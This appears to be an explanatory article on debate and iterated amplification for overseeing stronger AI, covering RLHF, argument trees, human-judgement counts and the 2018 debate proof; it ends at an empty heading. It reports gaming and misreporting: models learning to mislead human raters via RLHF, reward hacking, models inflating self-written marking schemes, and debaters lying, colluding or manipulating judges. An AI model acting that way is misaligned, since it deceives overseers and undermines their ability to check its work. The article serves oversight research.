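# Debate and Amplification as Ways to Supervise Stronger AI: Obfuscated Arguments and the Number of Human Judgements Needed

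## Why human judgements are scarce, and what it means to count them

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposed methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check directly. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which wins. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of a model, and a new model then learns to give the resulting answers straight away. Both methods date from the late 2010s. They split a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer the pieces, and they are practical only if the person has to answer few of them. The main threat to keeping that number small is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Theorists have since worked out how many judgements some kinds of debate need, and the number depends heavily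 on what one counts.

### How human ratings train a model

Some work can be checked automatically, for example by running tests on a program, but nobody can write such tests for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies have instead paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what counts as good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

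The standard way to turn human opinions into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it could work with very little human time. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

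P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised using these scores, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. For the simulated robots, the researchers used 700 human comparisons per task, which took under an hour at three to five seconds each.

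*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. For 33,000 prompts, they also ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. The language model was then trained using the reward model's scores on 31,000 prompts that no person had labelled. A penalty for straying far from its starting point limited how much it could exploit mistakes in the reward model. People preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But even on everyday requests, the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

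### When people cannot evaluate the output

A reward model learns what people approve of. If people cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, training rewards both equally, and the model being trained may gain more by becoming persuasive than by becoming correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this happens in ordinary training. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, while the model's actual accuracy barely changed. On programming problems, where people had ten minutes per program, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

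This evidence has not held up well. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll checked the code behind the original results. They found that in the story task the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. They did not repeat the trial with people, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

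A more modest conclusion remains, that a judge without the information needed to recognise a right answer cannot teach a model to give one. When the critics restored the cuts and kept their other changes, the model did not learn to cheat, but its accuracy stayed near chance. A person who cannot follow a proof or audit a large codebase is in much the same position as that judge.

Even when experts are able to check a result, they may not have enough time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within four days, though they regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step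 of a proof. People then have the much smaller job of deciding whether the formal statement matches the original problem, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed even this. The other proofs need expert readers. In their polemic *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. They also argue that the supply of human attention cannot keep up, which one can accept without agreeing that the release is pollution.

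The general problem is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues asked in 2022 how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Human time is scarce in the first definition, and human competence in the second. The two shortages worsen each other, since harder outputs also take longer to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people most want AI's help where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, but need that same judgement to know whether the help is any good.

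Scalable oversight is still mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production. The closest example may be a training method for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe this method as debate-like in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

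### Argument trees and the human oracle

Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up only the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice. Debate and amplification are meant to address this by breaking the argument for the paper into smaller parts.

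Suppose the paper claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and a reader would accept this if most published papers in the area were correct and supported it. The claim then splits into one sub-claim per published paper. Each of those might split again, into claims about that paper's data or calculations, until a person can judge each piece directly. The result is an argument tree. Its width q is the number of sub-claims at each split, its depth d is the number of successive splits from top to bottom, and its leaves are the claims at the bottom.

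The aggregator is the agreed rule that determines a claim's truth value from those of its sub-claims. Here it is a majority vote. Another common rule is "all must hold", as in a proof, where one false step invalidates the proof. The choice of rule strongly affects how easy it is to find errors. Suppose a debater asserts nine sub-claims and the conclusion is false. Under "all must hold", as few as one of the sub-claims may be false. Under majority vote, at least five must be false, so a spot check is much more likely to find one.

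Li and colleagues define an aggregator as an algorithm that takes a claim, its q sub-claims and q proposed answers. It must return the right answer to the claim whenever all the proposed answers are right. It may reject a split of the claim into sub-claims, for instance because a person could not easily verify that the sub-claims settle the claim, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses immediately. The parties fix the aggregator before the debate begins, but they usually build the tree of sub-claims during the debate.

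The mathematics models the person as an oracle, a black box that an algorithm can query but not inspect. The oracle takes a question, written as a string of n bits, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Each answer counts as one oracle query, or one human judgement. This is a drastic simplification. An oracle never tires, gives the same answer every time, and settles the truth of a leaf by definition, whereas the contractors in the GPT-3 work disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of cases. Treating the person as a black box is more realistic. Some of the most powerful results on interactive proofs depend on inspecting how the oracle works, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do the same with people, since it would amount to reading the code that implements human judgement.

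A tree of width 9 and depth 6 has 9^6 = 531,441 leaves. At one minute per leaf, a person would need 8,857 hours to judge them all, or more than four years of full-time work to settle a single question. Suppose the aggregator is "all must hold" at every split and exactly one leaf is false, which makes the top claim false. A judge who checks one random leaf has a 1 in 531,441 chance of finding the error, and would have to check about half the leaves for an even chance. Because random checks are so unlikely to find the false leaf, someone has to point the judge to it, and in a debate the opponent does this.

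### The complexity theory behind the proofs

Whether the opponent can do that job depends on how much computation it takes. The proofs describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the computation they need grows as the input gets longer.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list of names is an example. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

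NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding a seating plan that satisfies every guest at a large wedding may take a very long time, but checking a finished plan is quick.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, because a computer can follow one line of moves and replies at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. PSPACE contains NP, and it matters for debate because claims and rebuttals alternate much as moves and replies do.

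An unbounded debater can do any amount of computation, so it could play out every possible game of chess before choosing a move. Real models are bounded, meaning their computation is limited, so we may learn little about them from a proof that assumes unbounded debaters. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed sub-claim can be computationally much harder than producing the sub-claims.

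The rules of a debate need to provide two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win. For example, a debater who claims that 91 is not prime can point out that 91 = 7 × 13, whatever the opponent replies. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim, such as that 91 is prime. Either guarantee is easy to get alone, because a judge who accepts every claim provides completeness and one who rejects every claim provides soundness.

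### Four ways of counting

"How many human judgements does it take?" can mean at least four things, and a protocol can do very well on one and badly on another.

The proofs usually count the judgements needed to settle one question, meaning the oracle queries the judge makes. Checking every leaf of a tree takes q^d queries, or 531,441 in the example. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that an existing protocol, doubly-efficient debate, can cut this to a single query.

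The same footnote adds that the running time still grows in proportion to q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases. So the debaters' computation has to be counted separately. Part of it simulates the judge, because a debater who asserts that a leaf is true is in effect predicting what a person would say about it. The proofs also let debaters query the oracle. In an actual training run no person answers those queries, so the model has to predict the answers, which it can only have learned to do from human data of some kind.

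The amount a judge must read also matters, because a single judgement might concern one sentence or a transcript as long as a book. Debate query complexity measures this as the least number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to decide correctly. Even naming one leaf of the example tree takes 20 bits, because 19 bits can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

A developer who has to pay for the work may care most about the total number of human labels used in training, including those used to train a model of the judge. This total can be very different from the count per question. In the reinforcement-learning phase of the GPT-3 project, people judged none of the 31,000 prompts. But the reward model had learned from human rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, some of which may have overlapped with the 31,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs and so contained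 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of between 198,000 and about 1.2 million.

Experts can also supply their judgement as written standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) describes a method that records how specialists reason and turns this into rules for an automated judge. On neutrality, that judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus, where F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1. The amount of expert work then stays largely the same whether the judge decides a hundred cases or a million. If a debate protocol needed one human judgement per question, training on 31,000 questions would take 31,000 judgements. With an automated judge, it would take only the judgements used to build the judge, plus enough new ones to check that its decisions still match people's after the debaters have learned which arguments it favours.

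## Iterated distillation and amplification, 2016–2021

Iterated amplification is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), after the two steps it repeats. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, described the ideal form of the scheme in January 2016.

### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Waiting to see which design works better would take about ten years, so a model cannot easily learn from results. Call the person H and the model X. One round then goes like this:

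1. H reads the question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it, such as which design costs less to build.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and can put further sub-questions to further copies.
3. H combines what the copies have answered into an answer to the original question. This is amplification, and H and the copies together form the amplified system.
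4. X trains on many such questions and final answers until it can predict what the amplified system would answer. This is distillation. X now answers directly, without splitting the question.
5. The improved X replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns those answers. H can then pass easy questions to X and use its answers to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too.

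Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times to look ahead and find better ones. The network then trains to predict the moves that the search chose. The rules of Go determine who has won, but IDA has no outside score, so the only standard is how H splits questions and combines answers. When H decides how much disruption to accept for a cheaper transit system, X has to learn that value judgement too.

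### Humans consulting humans

Suppose that distillation worked perfectly and that H asked nine sub-questions each time. After the first round, X would answer as H does alone. After the second, it would answer as H does with nine equally capable assistants, making 10 people in all. The next round gives 1 + 9 × 10 = 91 people, and six rounds after the first, X would match a hierarchy of 597,871. They would fill an argument tree of width 9 and depth 6, with 531,441 people at the leaves and 66,430 above them splitting questions and combining answers, though H would have dealt with only one split at a time.

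Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who can consult a copy of that person, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody could build it, but it defines what the training is supposed to approximate.

HCH's usefulness depends first on whether hard questions can be split into easier ones. Cotra's summary states a very strong version of this premise, that above some threshold of general ability, a person with similarly able assistants and unlimited time and memory could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Christiano and colleagues need less than this for a single round. Ten copies of X that together do 10% better than one copy still give X something to learn from, however inefficient the arrangement. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite having to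 manage office politics, a problem copies of X do not have.

A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a harder case. A student who reaches it has spent weeks learning concepts and developing a feel for what works. A hierarchy of people who each spend 15 minutes on a fragment would have to write that knowledge down and pass it to one another, and it is not obvious that they could.

The scheme also requires H to judge each step reliably, and obfuscated arguments cast doubt on this for amplification as well as for debate. Any remaining errors must not accumulate from one level of the tree to the next.

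### How small errors compound

Suppose each step in a tree goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the conclusion needs all N steps to be right. The chance of a tree without any error is (1 − e)^N:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
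| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tree with 597,871 steps would have an even chance of containing no errors if the error rate were about one in 860,000 steps, but no person is that reliable.

This calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a tree with an error in it can still reach the right conclusion. If the aggregator is a majority vote, a few false sub-claims may not matter. Having three people answer every step and taking the majority answer also reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 36.6% to 97.1%. This triples the number of human judgements and works only if the three people make different mistakes. Three copies of the same model may well make the same one.

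### The first experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to output an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find the position after 12 shuffles, H asks one copy of X where the item is after six, then asks another copy where an item starting from there would be after six more. H can also look up single facts, such as the effect of one shuffle, and always gets the right answer.

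The experiment tested whether training stays stable when the model learns from its own earlier answers without an answer key. It could not show whether people can split real questions, because H was a short computer program in all five tasks.

To consult H as little as possible, the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to predict which sub-question H would ask next and how H would combine the answers. H′ then replaced H in producing nearly all the training data for X. The researchers had to keep updating H′ with new examples from H, because X's answers changed as X improved and H′ had to predict how H would respond to them.

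| Task | What the model has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Evaluate the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the cluster that contains a point | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
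| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all entries that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks in almost as few training steps, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed hundreds or thousands of times fewer calls to H than ordinary training needed correct answers, because H′ had to learn only how to break a problem down, which is much simpler than solving it. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more calls, since H′ might need to be a good language model before it could imitate a person.

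Errors grew only slightly with depth. X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. The tasks let H catch some errors. In the shortest-path task, for example, H checks that the point X proposes is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if the answers do not fit together. A person comparing transit designs has few checks that are as easy or as certain.

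### Factored cognition with people

The non-profit Ought studied whether people could do H's job. It called the subject factored cognition, which its *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought's experiments replaced the copies of X with more people, so that machine learning could not be the cause of a failure.

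In late 2018, groups of seven to ten volunteers from OpenAI and similar organisations worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each volunteer saw one question or sub-question and usually had 90 seconds to answer it, make notes or split it further. Ought (2018) reported that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the volunteers finished few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice, and described this approach, called factored cognition, as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

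A second experiment replaced the tree with a relay, in which each programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle before handing notes and code to a stranger. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle went through 41 people and remained unsolved, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. This is an example of the compounding problem, but the experiment is weak evidence about decomposition in general, because some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either and most of the puzzles received only a few short attempts.

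Ought's later work moved from answering questions to checking arguments. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review then rated one step each, and Ought rejected the claim if any step looked weak. Ought (2020) reported results for 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, so checking even these small arguments took a lot of human time.

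Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Accuracy was 65% for trees with one level of evidence and 69% for trees with two, using cut-offs that Ought picked after seeing the data. The difference may be due to chance. Other cut-offs lowered accuracy to 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

The "weakest link" rule also rejected many true claims. Even with the best cut-offs for two-level trees, it accepted only 10 of 24 based on the judges' ratings. The trees had about four steps on average, so if the errors were independent, this would correspond to wrongly rejecting roughly one step in five.

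Some of the mistakes came from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the evidence was that the review called them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed it. More judges per step would not have fixed this, because they would not have seen the information they needed.

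### Assistants that help to evaluate

In the version of IDA described so far, the copies of X help H write an answer. They could instead help H evaluate one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) calls this recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a simple assistant using ordinary human feedback. The assistant then helps the person evaluate a more capable model, which later helps evaluate the next.

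Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would be too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and a person rates the novel based on their reports. Unlike a model trained by imitation, this model can learn to write a better novel than the person and the assistants could write together, as long as they can recognise one. But the person may forget to ask about something. If no assistant checks the quality of the dialogue, for example, training can change it in any way. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the model it helps to train.

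### Summarising whole books

OpenAI ran the largest early test with real human labels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this step until one summary was left, usually after three rounds.

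People wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. A reward model was trained on these comparisons. Reading a full book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. The project used about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. Wu and colleagues estimate that the same working time would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

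The kind of judgement mattered as well as the number. For summaries of single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison also took people only about a third as long as a demonstration.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, and some human summaries received the same scores. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

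Full-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors compound. The labelling rules made this worse because people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, so an early mistake counted as fact from then on. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw the passage without the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original book, which might have caught such mistakes, but chose the simpler arrangement.

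Training on the upper levels of the tree did not help either. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the previous one, and the researchers could not rule out a bug. They found that people agreed with one another less when working from incoherent summaries, so labels from high in the tree are less reliable, at least until the lower levels work well.

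The project left out two parts of IDA. A fixed program split the books, so neither people nor the model decided how to divide the task, and nobody trained a model to summarise a whole book in one step. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need it split, though a person supervising them might.

### Models that split their own tasks, 2025–2026

Recent work on decomposition mostly aims to make models more capable, and usually has some way to check the results. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model breaks problems into sub-questions, and a second model trains with these as hints until it can solve the problems without them. This resembles distillation, but the problems come with known answers. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to pass sub-tasks to new copies of itself.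 The model, rather than a person in H's role, decides when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the results.

When a model invents its own sub-tasks, there is no answer key for grading them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) has the model write a marking scheme for each sub-task. If the model were rewarded for high marks under its own schemes, it could raise them without doing better work. An external verifier or judge therefore scores attempts at the sub-tasks, and the model learns to write schemes that rank successful attempts above failures. This method reduces the need for external supervision, but it is still only as trustworthy as the verifier or judge.

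The company Deep Cogito uses the name IDA for something closer to AlphaGo Zero. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the company gives a model extra computation to find better solutions and then trains it to produce them directly. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four models built on this approach, the largest with 671 billion parameters. These models show that amplification and distillation can be part of training a large model, but they do not test whether a person's way of splitting questions can serve as the standard for answers nobody can check.

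Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists two open questions: which tasks can usefully be split, and how to ensure that supervising the parts achieves what supervising the whole was meant to achieve.

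## Debate and its first proof, 2018

In amplification, a person has to think of the right sub-questions, and an error can go unnoticed because nobody asks about it. Debate has an opposing model search for errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after finding it while trying to understand amplification better.

### The game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and goes like this:

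1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, for example by asking who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. People don't normally argue under this rule, but it keeps the debate to a single line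 of argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical case, in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, where the code calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge can quickly check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

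Alice and Bob can be copies of one model trained through self-play, the method also used for AlphaGo Zero. As the model gets better at finding flaws, its answers must contain fewer of them to win. People do not have to judge every training debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. Irving and colleagues expected the reward model to need less data than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. After training, users need only the answer from step 2, without any debate.

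### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The method depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play will then find this strategy, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. Whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

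OpenAI researchers tested debate informally with a photo of a cat or a dog that two human debaters could see and the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Alice might say, truthfully, that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, might say it is a blade of grass. Alice can then point out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent a picture that fits every true detail, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. The honest player usually won. According to OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

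The honest player has an unusual advantage in this game because both players know the answer and revealing a pixel settles any dispute about its colour. Many disagreements are about interpretation, such as whether a pale line in an image is a whisker or a reflection, and a single pixel can't resolve them. Similarly, people who argue about a new drug or a policy often agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them.

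Irving and colleagues raised many objections to their own proposal. Judges may believe whatever they want to hear, and since a debate follows only one line of argument, the honest debater may have to rely on a premise that the judge rejects. Judges may also not understand the point in dispute. In a proof thousands of pages long, one debater might say that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate might narrow to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge can sometimes check such an inference by its form alone. But a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't, and only experiments can show how often people would miss it.

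Debate works poorly for some questions. If a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, refuting one of them proves little. The proposed remedy is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. The judge must then decide, for example, whether a stated confidence of 70% should have been 60%, which people are not good at. Other questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate. For these, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, though debate would be useless if that defence always worked.

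Training could go wrong even if honesty wins under perfect play, because real models only approximate perfect play. Two honest copies might lose the ability to expose lies, after which one could start lying and win for a while. Debate also uses more computation than training a model to answer directly, so developers might prefer a less safe method that uses less computation.

Finally, debate trains models to be convincing, which sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would make the game less adversarial, but nobody has a definition of honesty to reward, and the debaters could agree on a consistent lie. Irving and colleagues suggested keeping statements short because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. They added that Bob could win by pointing out an attempt at manipulation, but this helps only if Bob notices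 the attempt and the judge is still willing to listen to him.

### The proof

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, J, to find out what debate could achieve at best. J reads the question q and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice has shown that the answer is yes and 0 otherwise.

If nobody makes a statement, J has to work out the answer alone and can solve only the problems in P, the class that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If Alice makes one statement, J can solve the problems in NP, because she can supply a proof for it to check, such as a finished seating plan. If Bob may reply, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Further turns extend this pattern:

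∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … J(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ ("there is") marks Alice's choices, and ∀ ("for every") marks Bob's. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning first statement x₁, and after any reply x₂ she has another winning statement x₃, and so on. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply to anything she says. Under optimal play, the debater with the right answer therefore wins.

By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a polynomial number of statements and a polynomial-time J. Debate with optimal play can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. It cannot solve any problem outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory could play through all the possible debates one at a time.

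Chandra and colleagues had studied the mathematics of the same kind of contest in 1981 under different terminology, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, but using it for training was new. Amplification can in theory solve the same problems as debate, since PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. But amplification needs a person to come up with sub-questions that would reveal an error, whereas in debate the opponent does this, so the task may be too hard for any human as long as the opponent can do it.

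### Halving a computation with a million steps

Irving and colleagues explain that a short debate can settle the result of a very long computation because the debaters keep cutting their dispute in half.

Suppose a bank account has 2^20 = 1,048,576 transactions and everyone agrees on the opening balance. Alice states a closing balance that is £100 too high because she misrecorded transaction 700,000. In each round, she must state the balance at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half contains the error.

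| Round | Alice gives the balance after transaction | What Bob finds | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Correct, so the error is later | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | £100 too high, so the error is earlier | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Correct, so the error is later | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | £100 too high, so the error is earlier | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Correct, so the error is later | 1 |

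After 20 rounds, Alice and Bob agree on the balance before transaction 700,000 but disagree on the balance after it. The judge looks up that transaction and does one addition. Checking every transaction at one second each would take twelve days without a break.

Alice can invent a new balance in every round, but Bob can still catch her. The disputed stretch always begins with a correct balance and ends with a false one. Whatever balance she gives for the midpoint, one of the halves must also begin correct and end false, so it contains a false step. If Alice's closing balance is right, she can give the true balance every time, and Bob has no error to point to.

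The same procedure works for any deterministic computation with limited memory. An algorithm with m bits of memory, counting its place in the program as part of the memory, can be in at most 2^m different states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so an algorithm that finishes does so in fewer than 2^m steps. About m rounds of halving are therefore enough.

The proof does not work if the computation involves chance. Alice could then choose the outcomes of random events so that every step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. For example, she could claim that a thousand coin tosses all came up heads, and no single toss would look suspicious. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the theorem hold, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

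### What the debaters have to know

If Alice's closing balance is false, one of the halves must contain an error, however little Bob knows. The proof also requires Bob to identify that half in every round, so he has to know the true balance at the midpoint.

With a million transactions, Bob can add them up beforehand. But each extra round of debate doubles the length of the computation. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2^n. Alice states the total and the total for the lower half of the range, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they continue until one number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. But the fastest counting method they cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, the debate takes 200 rounds and the debaters' calculation takes about 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer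 that performs a billion billion steps per second.

A debater who cannot do the calculation has to guess. If Alice has made only one error and Bob picks the wrong half, she can truthfully defend everything in that half and win. If Bob picked correctly 99% of the time in each round, he would win 82% of 20-round debates. At 90% he would win 12%, and by tossing a coin, about one in a million.

An honest Alice has the same difficulty, since she must supply the true midpoints. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater must be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The 2018 proof allows this because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues name both assumptions as gaps for later theory to fill.

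The argument tree of width 9 and depth 6 shows how much debate depends on the assumption that the debaters are unbounded. If the top claim is false, at least one of the nine answers beneath it must be wrong, whichever aggregator the parties have agreed on. An unbounded opponent picks out a wrong answer, and the debate moves there. After six choices a single leaf is left, so the judge needs to make one judgement instead of 531,441. (The judge also has to read some of the debate to follow it to that leaf, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this reading in bits.) But if only one leaf is false and the opponent has to guess at every split, the debate is no more likely to reach that leaf than a judge who checks one leaf at random.

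### The pixel experiment
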